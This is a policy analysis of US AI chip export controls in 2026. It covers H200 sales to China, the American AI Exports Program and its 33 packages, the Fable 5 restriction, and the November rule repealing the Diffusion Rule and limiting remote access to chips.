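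Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last legislator whose approval the bills needed to be included in the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he gave it on 3 December 2026, his first signal of support for them. As of 4 December, the bills were not law and the negotiators had not released the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

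Scott gave his approval shortly before chairing a hearing with Huang. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's statement that the race with China was "not simply about market share" and would have a winner. In her opening statement, also in the transcript, the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him. So the leading senators of both parties on the committee that oversees export controls had rejected the administration's measure of success, or at least refused to rely on it.

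Huang was in a poor position to argue. He had resigned as chief executive in November after allegations about his private life that involved a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation over smuggled chips. He had since returned to the job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

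Huang was more cautious in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), than in his earlier campaign, and he did not ask for sales to China. He still wanted the world's AI infrastructure built on American technology, but added that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Banks pointed out that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now seemed to favour it.

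### Selling to a rival when AGI may be near

The harms of selling H200s to China come earlier than the benefits. A chip is most useful to a Chinese laboratory in its first few years, but keeping that laboratory on CUDA brings a benefit only when Huawei would otherwise have had a mature system to sell worldwide, which might be in the 2030s. Someone who expects AGI in 2028, and thinks the first country to build it could shut out the rest, should worry a great deal about China getting the chips and very little about which software its laboratories use.

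Someone who believes that AGI is near and will be decisive could still accept some sales. If all ten approved companies received their full allowance, they would have a million H200s, equal in processing performance to between 260,000 and 400,000 B300s. That is less than half of the million Blackwell chips that Musk alone had planned to have. The sales would therefore not put China ahead, but they could bring it closer, which matters if the American lead is only a few months. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H200s would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule began to control models. A company with 100,000 would need about four weeks. Someone with this view of AGI could therefore accept the number of chips China had received by late 2026 and still worry about the number Washington had approved.

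The sales could also be defended as part of a trade deal. If China could delay American data centres by withholding rare-earth magnets or other materials, selling it some older chips might protect America's own expansion. Lutnick's account of the H20 deal suggests this reasoning. But if the sales are a concession made in return for something else, Washington should want to sell as few chips as the deal allows, whereas Lutnick and Sacks presented the sales as good in themselves.

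They fit better with what Sacks said about AGI in August 2025, that no rapid take-off was happening and that the leading models were staying close together. If that continues for ten or fifteen years, a few hundred thousand H200s will be obsolete long before the contest is over, but it might still matter whose software Chinese developers learned.

The 18-month ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would suit people who expect AGI soon. If Trump signed it in December 2026, it would run until at least June 2028, which covers the dates that Anthropic and *AI 2027* have given. For someone who expects AGI in 2035, 18 months is too short to matter much.

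Beijing has not acted as if AGI would soon decide the contest either. If it believed this, it would probably have let Chinese companies collect the chips in Hong Kong and worried about Huawei later. This is only weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, because the companies could also rent American chips in other countries.

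## The American AI Exports Program, October 2025 to December 2026

The Trump administration set up the American AI Exports Program to help American companies find customers abroad. Nvidia could not sell many chips in China without Beijing's approval, but in most other countries American companies mainly needed willing customers. The Commerce Department runs the program under Trump's July 2025 executive order. It selects packages of American AI products, which US officials then offer to foreign governments and companies.

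Commerce now calls the program the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", its new label for AI. *National SI Center*, a web page from Commerce's export promotion agency, the International Trade Administration, also calls the 2025 AI Action Plan the "SI Action Plan".

### From request for comments to call for proposals

In October 2025 the International Trade Administration asked the public how the programme should work. Its Federal Register notice contains 28 numbered questions, including which countries to put first, how to judge proposals and which kinds of federal help companies would find most useful. In one question the agency asked whether a foreign company could take part as its country's "national champion", and in another it suggested a "trusted partner" status for foreign governments and companies.

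Comments were due by 28 November, but Axios' *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025) reports that Commerce extended the deadline to 13 December and that some companies found the plans unclear. Commerce received 238 comments. The executive order had required it to set up the programme by 21 October 2025, but companies could not submit proposals until 1 April 2026 and then had until 30 June.

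The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set the rules for pre-set consortia, which are standing teams that offer all five layers listed in the executive order, from hardware to applications. Each consortium had to name a target country or region and its foreign competitors there, but it did not need a buyer. The biggest supplier in each layer, by value, had to be a member. One member could cover several layers, and there was no minimum number of members, so a large company could supply most of a consortium's offering by itself.

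Each consortium also needed an "anchor member" to submit the proposal and deal with the government. The anchor member had to be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, no foreign parent, and experience selling abroad.

### The 51% presumption and the limits on foreign suppliers

Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware layer is American. The call defines American content as value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. It does not mention chip design, which could determine whether a package reaches 51%. Suppose the hardware layer consists of $70 million in chips made in Taiwan and $30 million in American-made servers and cooling equipment. If none of the chips' price counts as American, the package reaches only 30%. If $30 million of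 the chips' price counts for their American design, it reaches 60%.

The test is softer than it sounds. Commerce can still choose a package that falls short, and it can reject one that passes.

The call is stricter about "countries of concern", a list set by law that includes China. A consortium cannot have members, subcontractors or local partners based in these countries or under majority control from them. It must also disclose any hardware such companies provide, which suggests some Chinese parts could remain in a package as long as Commerce knows about them.

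A model's owner generally has to be at least 51% American. An American company can also meet this requirement for someone else's open model by deploying, adapting and supporting it, so a package could include a French open model. It could not include a DeepSeek model, although one running on Nvidia chips would have counted as a success by Sacks's measure of June 2025. The call does not stop a buyer from installing a Chinese model on the same chips later.

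The program kept a narrow form of the national champion idea and dropped the trusted partner idea. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models, but only in its home country. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, gives the example of Mistral providing the models for a package aimed at France, with American companies supplying the other layers. This limit does not apply to data systems, security or applications, so a German software company could lead the applications layer of a package for Brazil if the anchor member were American.

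### How Commerce chooses and what it offers

After consulting the other agencies named in the executive order, Commerce decides whether a proposal serves the national interest. It does not use a scoring formula or limit the number of winners. Under the call, it considers compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. A proposal generally has a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, but Commerce may choose packages for any market.

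The call has no equivalent of BIS's condition that chip sales to China must not delay American customers' orders. An official who expected computing power to decide a race to AGI within a few years would probably have asked for such a condition.

A chosen package goes on a public "menu" and receives one or more kinds of help. American officials may introduce the companies to foreign governments and lobby for them, or present the package at events. BIS may review related licence applications sooner. Commerce may also pass financing requests to the federal lenders with priority.

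None of this guarantees a licence, a loan or a contract. Each lender still applies its own standards, so it could turn down a consortium that has been given priority. Commerce does not promise to lobby for a package in any particular way, and it can support a rival consortium for the same sale. The companies get no exemption from competition law and pay for their own proposals.

Faster licence review helps only when a sale needs a licence. When the call opened, exporters in practice did not need one to send H100s to an ordinary buyer in Brazil or Indonesia, two of the markets GPPi thought the programme would target. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences for advanced chips going to those two countries and three others, though American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.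 The Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau and runs the programme, therefore made the programme's help with licences more valuable by requiring them for more countries.

### 78 applications, 33 packages

Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). IANS's *US steps up AI minerals race against China* (2026) reports that David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, told Congress this was probably three times what officials had estimated. But GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said it was far fewer than expected. The two groups may have had different estimates in mind.

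On 16 November 2026, Commerce named the first 33 packages, about 42% of the applications. Under its own targets, it should have decided by about 19 September on any complete proposal submitted on the last day. The call had promised to select every proposal that served the national interest, so the number was not a quota.

One of the 33 comes from Salesforce, an American business software company. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, and uses Informatica to manage data. Its AI agents run on Salesforce's xGen models and other companies' models through Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Kendall Collins, who runs the company's government cloud business, leads the bid.

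Unlike the campus in Abu Dhabi, the package would consist mostly of software and cloud services, and a ministry that bought it might never own a chip. Such a sale could increase the share of AI users who rely on American products while moving little computing power abroad. It should therefore worry people who expect AGI soon much less than the Gulf agreements do.

Commerce also scheduled a second track, for "on-demand" consortia, to open for applications on 30 November. These consortia form around a particular deal and need only the layers it requires, according to the US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. This track should produce better evidence about the programme than the 33 packages, which count sellers, because each on-demand application has to start from a specific opportunity abroad.

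### The National SI Center and Pax Silica

The National SI Center in San Francisco, which Commerce opened in March 2026 as the National AI Center, receives proposals for the programme and gives AI companies a single place to ask for help with exporting. Its export specialists work with colleagues in other American cities and with commercial officers at embassies. In July, MeriTalk reported, Commerce also gave the centre the job of connecting federal agencies with companies whose AI the agencies might use.

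The embassy officers belong to the Foreign Commercial Service, which has about 200 staff and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. At Fogel's hearing, legislators questioned whether this was enough. Fogel replied that the service's offices covered about 95% of the world's economic output. This is a good answer if the aim is revenue, but a weaker one if the aim is to reach governments before Chinese suppliers do, because the countries that produce the other 5% presumably include many poor ones where a cheap Chinese offer would be hard to beat.

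Pax Silica, which Qatar joined in January 2026, is run by the State Department. It brings together governments that want secure supplies of what AI depends on, while the exports programme is for selling the finished products. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, describes the two as working together to promote and protect American exports.

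Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026. For the EU this was a change from the Diffusion Rule, under which BIS had put 17 member states in the middle tier. GPPi still sees a difference in tone between Pax Silica, which is presented as a partnership, and the exports programme, whose message is to buy American. Even so, Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens were among the European companies that responded with some enthusiasm to the 2025 request for comments.

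### Deals that would have happened anyway

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Commerce has left the main strategic decisions to industry. The department gave companies little guidance on which markets mattered, how it would judge their proposals, or what foreign governments needed. Companies will propose the sales they already want to make, so the government may promote deals that would have gone ahead without it. If Commerce helps to close ten deals worth $100 million each, and eight would have happened anyway, it has added $200 million in exports, not $1 billion.

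There is some evidence for this. Winter-Levy and Tawil identify a South Korean data centre as the first project that the government marketed under the programme. South Korea is a rich ally that could buy chips almost freely even under the Diffusion Rule. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it had little need for introductions to foreign governments, though it may have needed them in some countries.

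Consensus Drift's newsletter article *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* calls this pull towards easy markets "commercial gravity". It also describes a political pull towards deals that officials and well-connected businesspeople want for their own reasons. Commerce's wide discretion makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether either pull is influencing its decisions. GPPi also warns that the lack of clear criteria could allow cronyism.

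Leicht gives the best reply in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*. He argues that foreign governments won't import American AI on their own, and that official support makes some deals happen that otherwise would not. It also makes others happen earlier, before a Chinese supplier arrives. On this view, even a deal that the market would have produced in 2029 may be worth promoting in 2026. That depends on customers staying with their first supplier, which is more plausible for a ministry's data systems than for the model that runs on them.

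Winter-Levy and Tawil do not want to abolish the programme. They want the government to support a deal only if it would not happen otherwise, and to ask further questions before it does:

- Is the customer serious, and is it in a "swing state" that might choose either American or Chinese technology?
- Will the product be hard enough to replace that it leads to more American sales?
- Is there credible evidence that the buyer wants it, a business plan, and a seller with a good record?
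- Will the seller check its customers and take precautions against hackers and smugglers?

They think that in rare cases the government should start the deal itself. Commerce and the US Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies, would turn a foreign partner's needs into a written specification. American companies would compete to meet it, and the partner would choose between them. Federal lenders would then support whichever eligible bid won. This reverses the pre-set track, where companies design the package before officials look for a buyer.

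They admit that these tests conflict. Deals that need government help are the most likely to fail commercially, and countries where China is a real competitor are the most likely to want both American and Chinese suppliers. A strict programme would therefore support fewer deals and lose more of them, which is awkward for officials who have to report results to Congress.

Commerce's public statements since then do not really answer the criticism. A month later, Fogel testified about the number of applications, but a programme that subsidised easy sales would also attract many. He told the same hearing that America had to win the race and that second place was "not an option". The on-demand track partly answers the criticism in practice, because a specific deal is easier to test than a general offer. For each deal it supports, Commerce could also publish which other suppliers the buyer was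 considering.

### What foreign buyers want to control

Many governments say they want "sovereign AI", but they mean different things by it. Lawfare quotes India's technology ministry, which defines it as a country's ability to develop and manage AI independently, keep control of its data and meet local needs. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) cites a British minister who defines it as having the strategic leverage to ensure access to the technology. It also describes a February 2026 declaration in which delegates from more than 100 countries called for "complete independence" from foreign platforms, though few of those countries could achieve it. The Trump administration defines sovereign AI as owning and using the best technology, which favours American sellers.

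CNAS thinks the programme needs a better offer for these governments. American cloud companies can already provide part of it through confidential computing, which lets a customer use AI on sensitive data without letting the cloud company read it. At least two American providers offered this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa by April 2026. It costs more than ordinary cloud service, and CNAS suggests that federal finance could cover some of the difference.

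Confidential computing protects a customer's data from being read, but it does not prevent service interruptions. A government worried about interruptions might insist on a domestic data centre, but CNAS points out that this can backfire. When Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE, Emirati data-localisation rules limited the use of backups abroad, and banking and payments suffered severe outages.

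Local control is easiest with an open model, since a ministry that has downloaded the weights can adapt the model and keep running it even if US policy changes. For this reason, CNAS wants American open models to be among those offered, once they have been tested for dangerous abilities. These models would also compete more directly with Chinese open models. According to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and pre-trained models for customers with little technical expertise.

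Governments also want their own companies to share in the work. When Honduras launched a sovereign AI platform in November 2025, the Californian company MeetKai built it through Hondutel, the state telephone company, which gave MeetKai the official standing it lacked. CNAS presents this partnership as a model for the programme. But MeetKai arranged it several months before Commerce asked for proposals, which suggests that some companies can find such partners without federal help.

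Full-stack packages are compatible with all of this up to a point. The seller must cover all five layers, but a buyer may take only some of them. A consortium can use local partners and American open models, and it can build a data centre that the customer owns, but it may not want to. IFP's *America’s AI Exports Program* recommends that, for countries that are not close allies, the government should prefer cloud services run by American companies to sales of hardware alone, partly because the services are more secure and create more "stickiness", which a customer might call lock-in. An American operator can also cut off a customer who misuses the chips, which gives people who worry about AGI another reason to agree with IFP, but many buyers are afraid of that power.

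### The Fable 5 cut-off

In June 2026, while companies were still preparing their applications, the government gave buyers an example of that power by putting export controls on Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5. Officials disagreed with the company about whether the model was safe to release. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* describes an order to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The administration later lifted the controls.

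Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the abrupt decision showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to those in charge. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with national security. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the episode might not be repeated, though he expected companies to prepare for losing a layer of their stack without warning. Ball's conclusion goes too far, since Commerce later chose 33 packages, but a foreign hospital that disagrees with him could still hesitate if it thinks the same thing could happen again.

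How likely that is depends partly on how quickly AI improves. If models improve slowly, Washington may rarely have reason to withhold one, and buyers can treat June 2026 as a one-off. If AGI is close, each new model is more likely to have abilities that officials do not want abroad, and customers who have built on American models lose more if access stops. GPPi expects the United States to gain from aggressively exporting the AI it does not restrict, even if it keeps its most advanced models to itself. The programme would then be selling models less capable than America's best, and its main competitors would be cheaper Chinese open models that Washington cannot switch off.

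## November 2026: the rule's formal repeal and new limits on remote access

On 16 November 2026, the day it named the first 33 export packages, the Commerce Department released a regulation that repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The regulation also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad without a licence and added licence requirements for five countries. It took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. By then the Diffusion Rule had been on the books for 18 months while officials were under orders not to enforce it, which had caused problems.

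### A rule in force that nobody enforced

The first question was whether BIS could suspend a regulation with a press release. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO, Congress's audit office, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to strike it down under special procedures. Commerce had not sent the May 2025 announcement to Congress or GAO. It told GAO that the announcement was only a first step towards repeal and a notice to the public of how officials would use their discretion.

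GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued a day short of a year after the announcement, accepts half of this. The planned repeal was not final, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But the order not to enforce the rule was final, and it had in effect set aside the licensing and reporting duties of every company under the rule. GAO concluded that this order was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

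After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that no valid action excused anyone from complying with it. A company that had shipped 60,000 H100s to Malaysia without a licence was relying on a promise not to enforce the rule, made by officials who could change their minds. BIS did not start enforcing the rule after the decision, but repealing it properly was the safest solution.

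BIS had already tried to repeal the framework. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it promised to repeal "portions" of the framework and to write a more streamlined one for exporting American AI. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that BIS then planned a formal repeal by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. In July, Kessler told Congress that no replacement was coming, and BIS missed the September date by seven weeks.

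Lawyers had been guessing at the rule's replacement since the announcement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possibilities, including a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers, an end to the exceptions for small orders, and, closest to the eventual outcome, targeted controls on Southeast Asia and other places where smugglers operate.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

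The second problem was a drafting accident. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. When Biden's officials wrote the Diffusion Rule, they moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the new worldwide licence requirement. That made sense because a rule that covered every buyer also covered Chinese subsidiaries. But when Trump's officials stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, it was unclear whether they had also suspended the older one, which now existed only as part of the new one.

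BIS answered on Sunday 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which explains that the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries had never lapsed, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. The non-enforcement policy applied only to buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023".

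*US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, is more critical, describing a potential loophole that Commerce itself had created a year earlier. Companies might have used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and even its newer Rubin chips, to Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia.

BIS probably had the better legal argument, since in its May 2025 announcement it had objected to new burdens and given no sign of wanting to free Chinese companies from an old one. But it seems to have thought that some exporters had read the announcement differently and shipped chips. In the guidance, it assured genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", and it directed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Neither step would have been very useful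 if nobody had shipped anything. The number of chips exported through this gap is not publicly known, so it is hard to tell whether the gap did serious harm or was mainly a legal question.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The November rule restores the pre-2025 licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Other countries face no general licence requirement, so the tiers and country caps no longer apply. BIS also removed several of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions and the entire control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

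The control on model weights had become more important while nobody was enforcing it. BIS had set its threshold at 10^26 operations, roughly double the largest training runs of January 2025. If American developers kept increasing training compute fivefold a year, the rate Anthropic had cited, the largest runs would have passed the threshold within about five months. By late 2026 the control would probably have covered most leading closed models, unless good open models had raised the threshold.

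Officials can still restrict a particular model, as they did with Fable 5 in June, but developers no longer have a published threshold for judging in advance whether they may send their weights abroad. People who think the best model could decide the contest with China might consider this the most important part of the repeal, since a thief or a careless employee can send weights across a border far more easily than a hundred thousand chips. The control never addressed theft directly, though its security conditions, which have also been repealed, might have helped prevent it.

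BIS kept two parts of the Biden rule. One is the manufacturing exception, which lets companies receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them. This exception is presumably more useful now, because a factory in Malaysia that builds chips into servers would otherwise need a licence to receive the chips.

The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The administration repealed the Diffusion Rule but kept this part, which BIS needs for its new control on data centres worldwide. Without it, a Taiwanese chip bound for a German data centre with Chinese customers might be outside American law.

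### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could still rent access to them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that this was possible because BIS had long understood an export to mean sending products, software or source code abroad, or making software available for download there. When a customer in Shanghai rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are, and the customer only sends in data and receives results. BIS also did not count it as an export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they could not download it.

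This was a reasonable reading of the regulations, but it made less sense as AI improved. Export controls on chips are meant to deny access to their computing power, which customers can rent remotely without obtaining the chips.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cites a perceived gap in the agency's powers as one reason for the bill. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate's version, according to Mondaq, a website that republishes legal notes.

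The November rule does not need the bill because it still regulates chips rather than renting itself. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Wiley concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

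The new control depends on where the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent. It covers data centres outside arms-embargoed countries, including in Germany and Japan. BIS had restricted data centres inside arms-embargoed countries since 2022 or 2023, so Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is wrong to summarise the rule as a restriction on data centres "in arms-embargoed nations".

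The new limits on remote access seem not to cover data centres in the United States. The licence requirement applies to exporting chips, re-exporting them, or transferring them within a foreign country, and an American company that installs chips in Virginia does none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the target as remote computing arrangements in third countries. If this reading is right, a Shanghai company might still rent a large cluster in Virginia, where American officials could at least inspect it.

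### How much 12 million TPP is

The threshold is 12 million TPP. At 15,825 TPP for each H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 758

So a data centre can provide such customers with the equivalent of about 760 H100s before its chip suppliers need a licence. For Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of about 60,000, the number is 200. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception would have allowed a single buyer each year.

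With 758 H100s, a company as skilled as DeepSeek could repeat V3's final training run in about five months. Training a model with 10^26 operations on the same chips would take more than ten years at 40% of peak speed. The threshold therefore shuts out anyone training a frontier model while letting universities and small companies continue their work.

According to Morrison Foerster, the total is the computing power a site provides to companies from these countries, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would presumably put a data centre over the limit. BIS also adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, an operator could have stayed under the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of ten connected buildings.

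The threshold limits training more than inference, although BIS wrote it to cover both. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. These would work quite well for serving a finished model, since each site can answer users' questions on its own. They would be poorly suited to training a large model, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly.

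On paper, however, the Trump administration has restricted inference more than the Biden administration did. The Diffusion Rule expressly let validated data centres rent chips to foreign customers for inference. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the new limit applies to nearly any use, with an exception for commercial systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media. Several of China's biggest technology companies depend on such systems, so the exception could be large. The limit's effect will depend largely on whether an operator can tell a cluster that recommends videos from one that trains a language model.

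BIS anticipated some other ways around the rule:

- The control applies to changes of use after the sale. An operator that buys chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Shanghai company has to consider whether it needs a licence, even if it was not part of the original export.
- There is no allowance for small amounts of American content. Normally a foreign-made product can fall outside American rules if only a small share of it is controlled. Here a controlled chip stays controlled inside a foreign server.
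- Exporters need a licence if they know the computing power is "to or for" a restricted company, which should make it harder to rent through a middleman.

All of this depends on what the exporter and the operator know. Nvidia often sells to a company that builds servers, which sells them to a cloud provider, which rents them to customers Nvidia has never met. A licence requirement based on knowledge works only to the extent that each company asks the next about its customers.

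Chips already installed are harder to control, because they may never cross a border again. BIS gave data centres that were already over the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is closer to a threat than to an ordinary legal duty, but the threat is strong, because operators need to buy the next generation of chips to stay in business.

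The policy fits awkwardly with the January 2026 rule on direct sales. Washington has approved sales of up to 100,000 H200s to ByteDance, yet a Malaysian data centre that wants to rent 1,000 of them to the company has to involve BIS. An official who worried mainly about computing power might have done the reverse, because an operator can cut off a tenant but nobody can take back chips that are already in Shanghai. The best defence of the difference is that BIS can attach conditions to each sale it approves, whereas it did not know who was renting which chips. A tenant could also train a model and keep the weights after losing access to the chips.

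Renting to Chinese companies had been a success in terms of market share. A Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips, whose main customer was ByteDance, added to the American share of the world's computing power and kept Chinese developers working with Nvidia's software. BIS still says it is committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology, but for customers from China it has put America's lead in computing power ahead of market share.

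### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

The rule came out while Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, was in the news. The Information, which also published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, linked a former Megaspeed executive in a headline to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. That is nearly three times the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026. At $24,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy about 290,000 H200s, or fewer of the more expensive Blackwell chips.

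These are suspicions and press reports, and it matters where the chips ended up. Smuggling them into China would already have been illegal, and a new rule on renting would not have stopped it. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them over the internet, that may have been entirely legal. BIS's limits on renting address this remote use, and its licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia helps against smuggling.

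Megaspeed probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Wiley called the rule "long-awaited", and the House had passed its bill on the same subject ten months earlier. But BIS left the gap open through all of 2025 and most of 2026, then closed it within days of Nvidia's chief executive resigning, when lawyers were predicting intense scrutiny from Congress. The Information reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

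In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with ordering and writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The press release does not explain why this one was different. The White House may no longer have trusted the Commerce Department to act, or Commerce may have wanted others to share the blame if the industry objected. Either way, BIS officials now have to interpret and enforce a complicated rule that they did not write.

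### Five countries in place of a middle tier

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, along with well over a hundred other countries. Most of the countries that complained loudest about that tier, such as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, do not face the requirement.

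The table shows how the changes affect a few cases, assuming that the first three buyers rent no more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies.

| Case | Diffusion Rule, as written | May 2025 to November 2026, in practice | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company buys 60,000 H100s for Malaysia | Validated status, or a doubled country cap | No licence | Licence |
| American cloud company buys the same for Malaysia | Universal status, with at most 7% of its computing power there | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
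| Swiss company buys the same for Switzerland | Validated status, or a doubled country cap | No licence | No licence |
| Shanghai company's subsidiary buys chips for Malaysia | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence, though some exporters may have thought otherwise | Licence |
| Shanghai company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for inference | Permitted at a validated data centre | Permitted for ordinary commercial use | Data centre's suppliers need a licence |

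For the Malaysian company, the new system is simpler than the Diffusion Rule but harder to plan around. The company faces no fixed cap, so BIS could approve 60,000 chips or 600,000, but it has no published number to count on. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have looked up how many chips it could hold in 2027 if it passed the vetting.

American companies do not need a licence in the five countries if the exporters of the chips file monthly reports. This exemption also covers local subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but not companies from allied countries. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Japanese cloud provider could have applied for the same universal status as Microsoft and then built in Malaysia. Now Microsoft can build there without a licence, while the Japanese provider has to apply to BIS for one.

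This could be a security measure, because American officials can more easily inspect and punish American companies. It also gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres, even though the Diffusion Rule's critics had accused Biden of rigging the market. It does fit IFP's advice to favour American-run cloud services in countries that are not close allies.

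Smugglers can move to countries that are not on the short list, as supporters of the Diffusion Rule had warned. Carnegie had named India and Latin America as likely next stops, and BIS has now listed Brazil but not India. To deter other countries from becoming the next route, Commerce has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, put their companies on the Entity List or add them to the five listed countries. This lets BIS respond quickly, but only after it has noticed the smuggling.

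The rule also tightens checks at the start of the supply chain. Contract chipmakers and packaging companies already have to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to show this when it has neither approved nor authorised the chip's designer, depending on where the designer or its parent is located. For example, a chipmaker will find it harder to accept an order from a new design company in Singapore based on the customer's own description of the chip.

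### "Super intelligence" in official documents

In its press release on the rule, BIS refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The chips are the same ones it called AI chips a few months earlier. The new term could easily mislead readers who know it from debates about AI, where superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.

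The phrase "super intelligence" comes from Trump, who announced on 22 September 2026 that official documents would use it, according to Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. The next day, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term was already in use. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and in documents whose wording the law does not fix.

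*Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition. *AI by any other name* (Dickey) explains that until Congress adopts one, the existing legal definitions of AI do not change.

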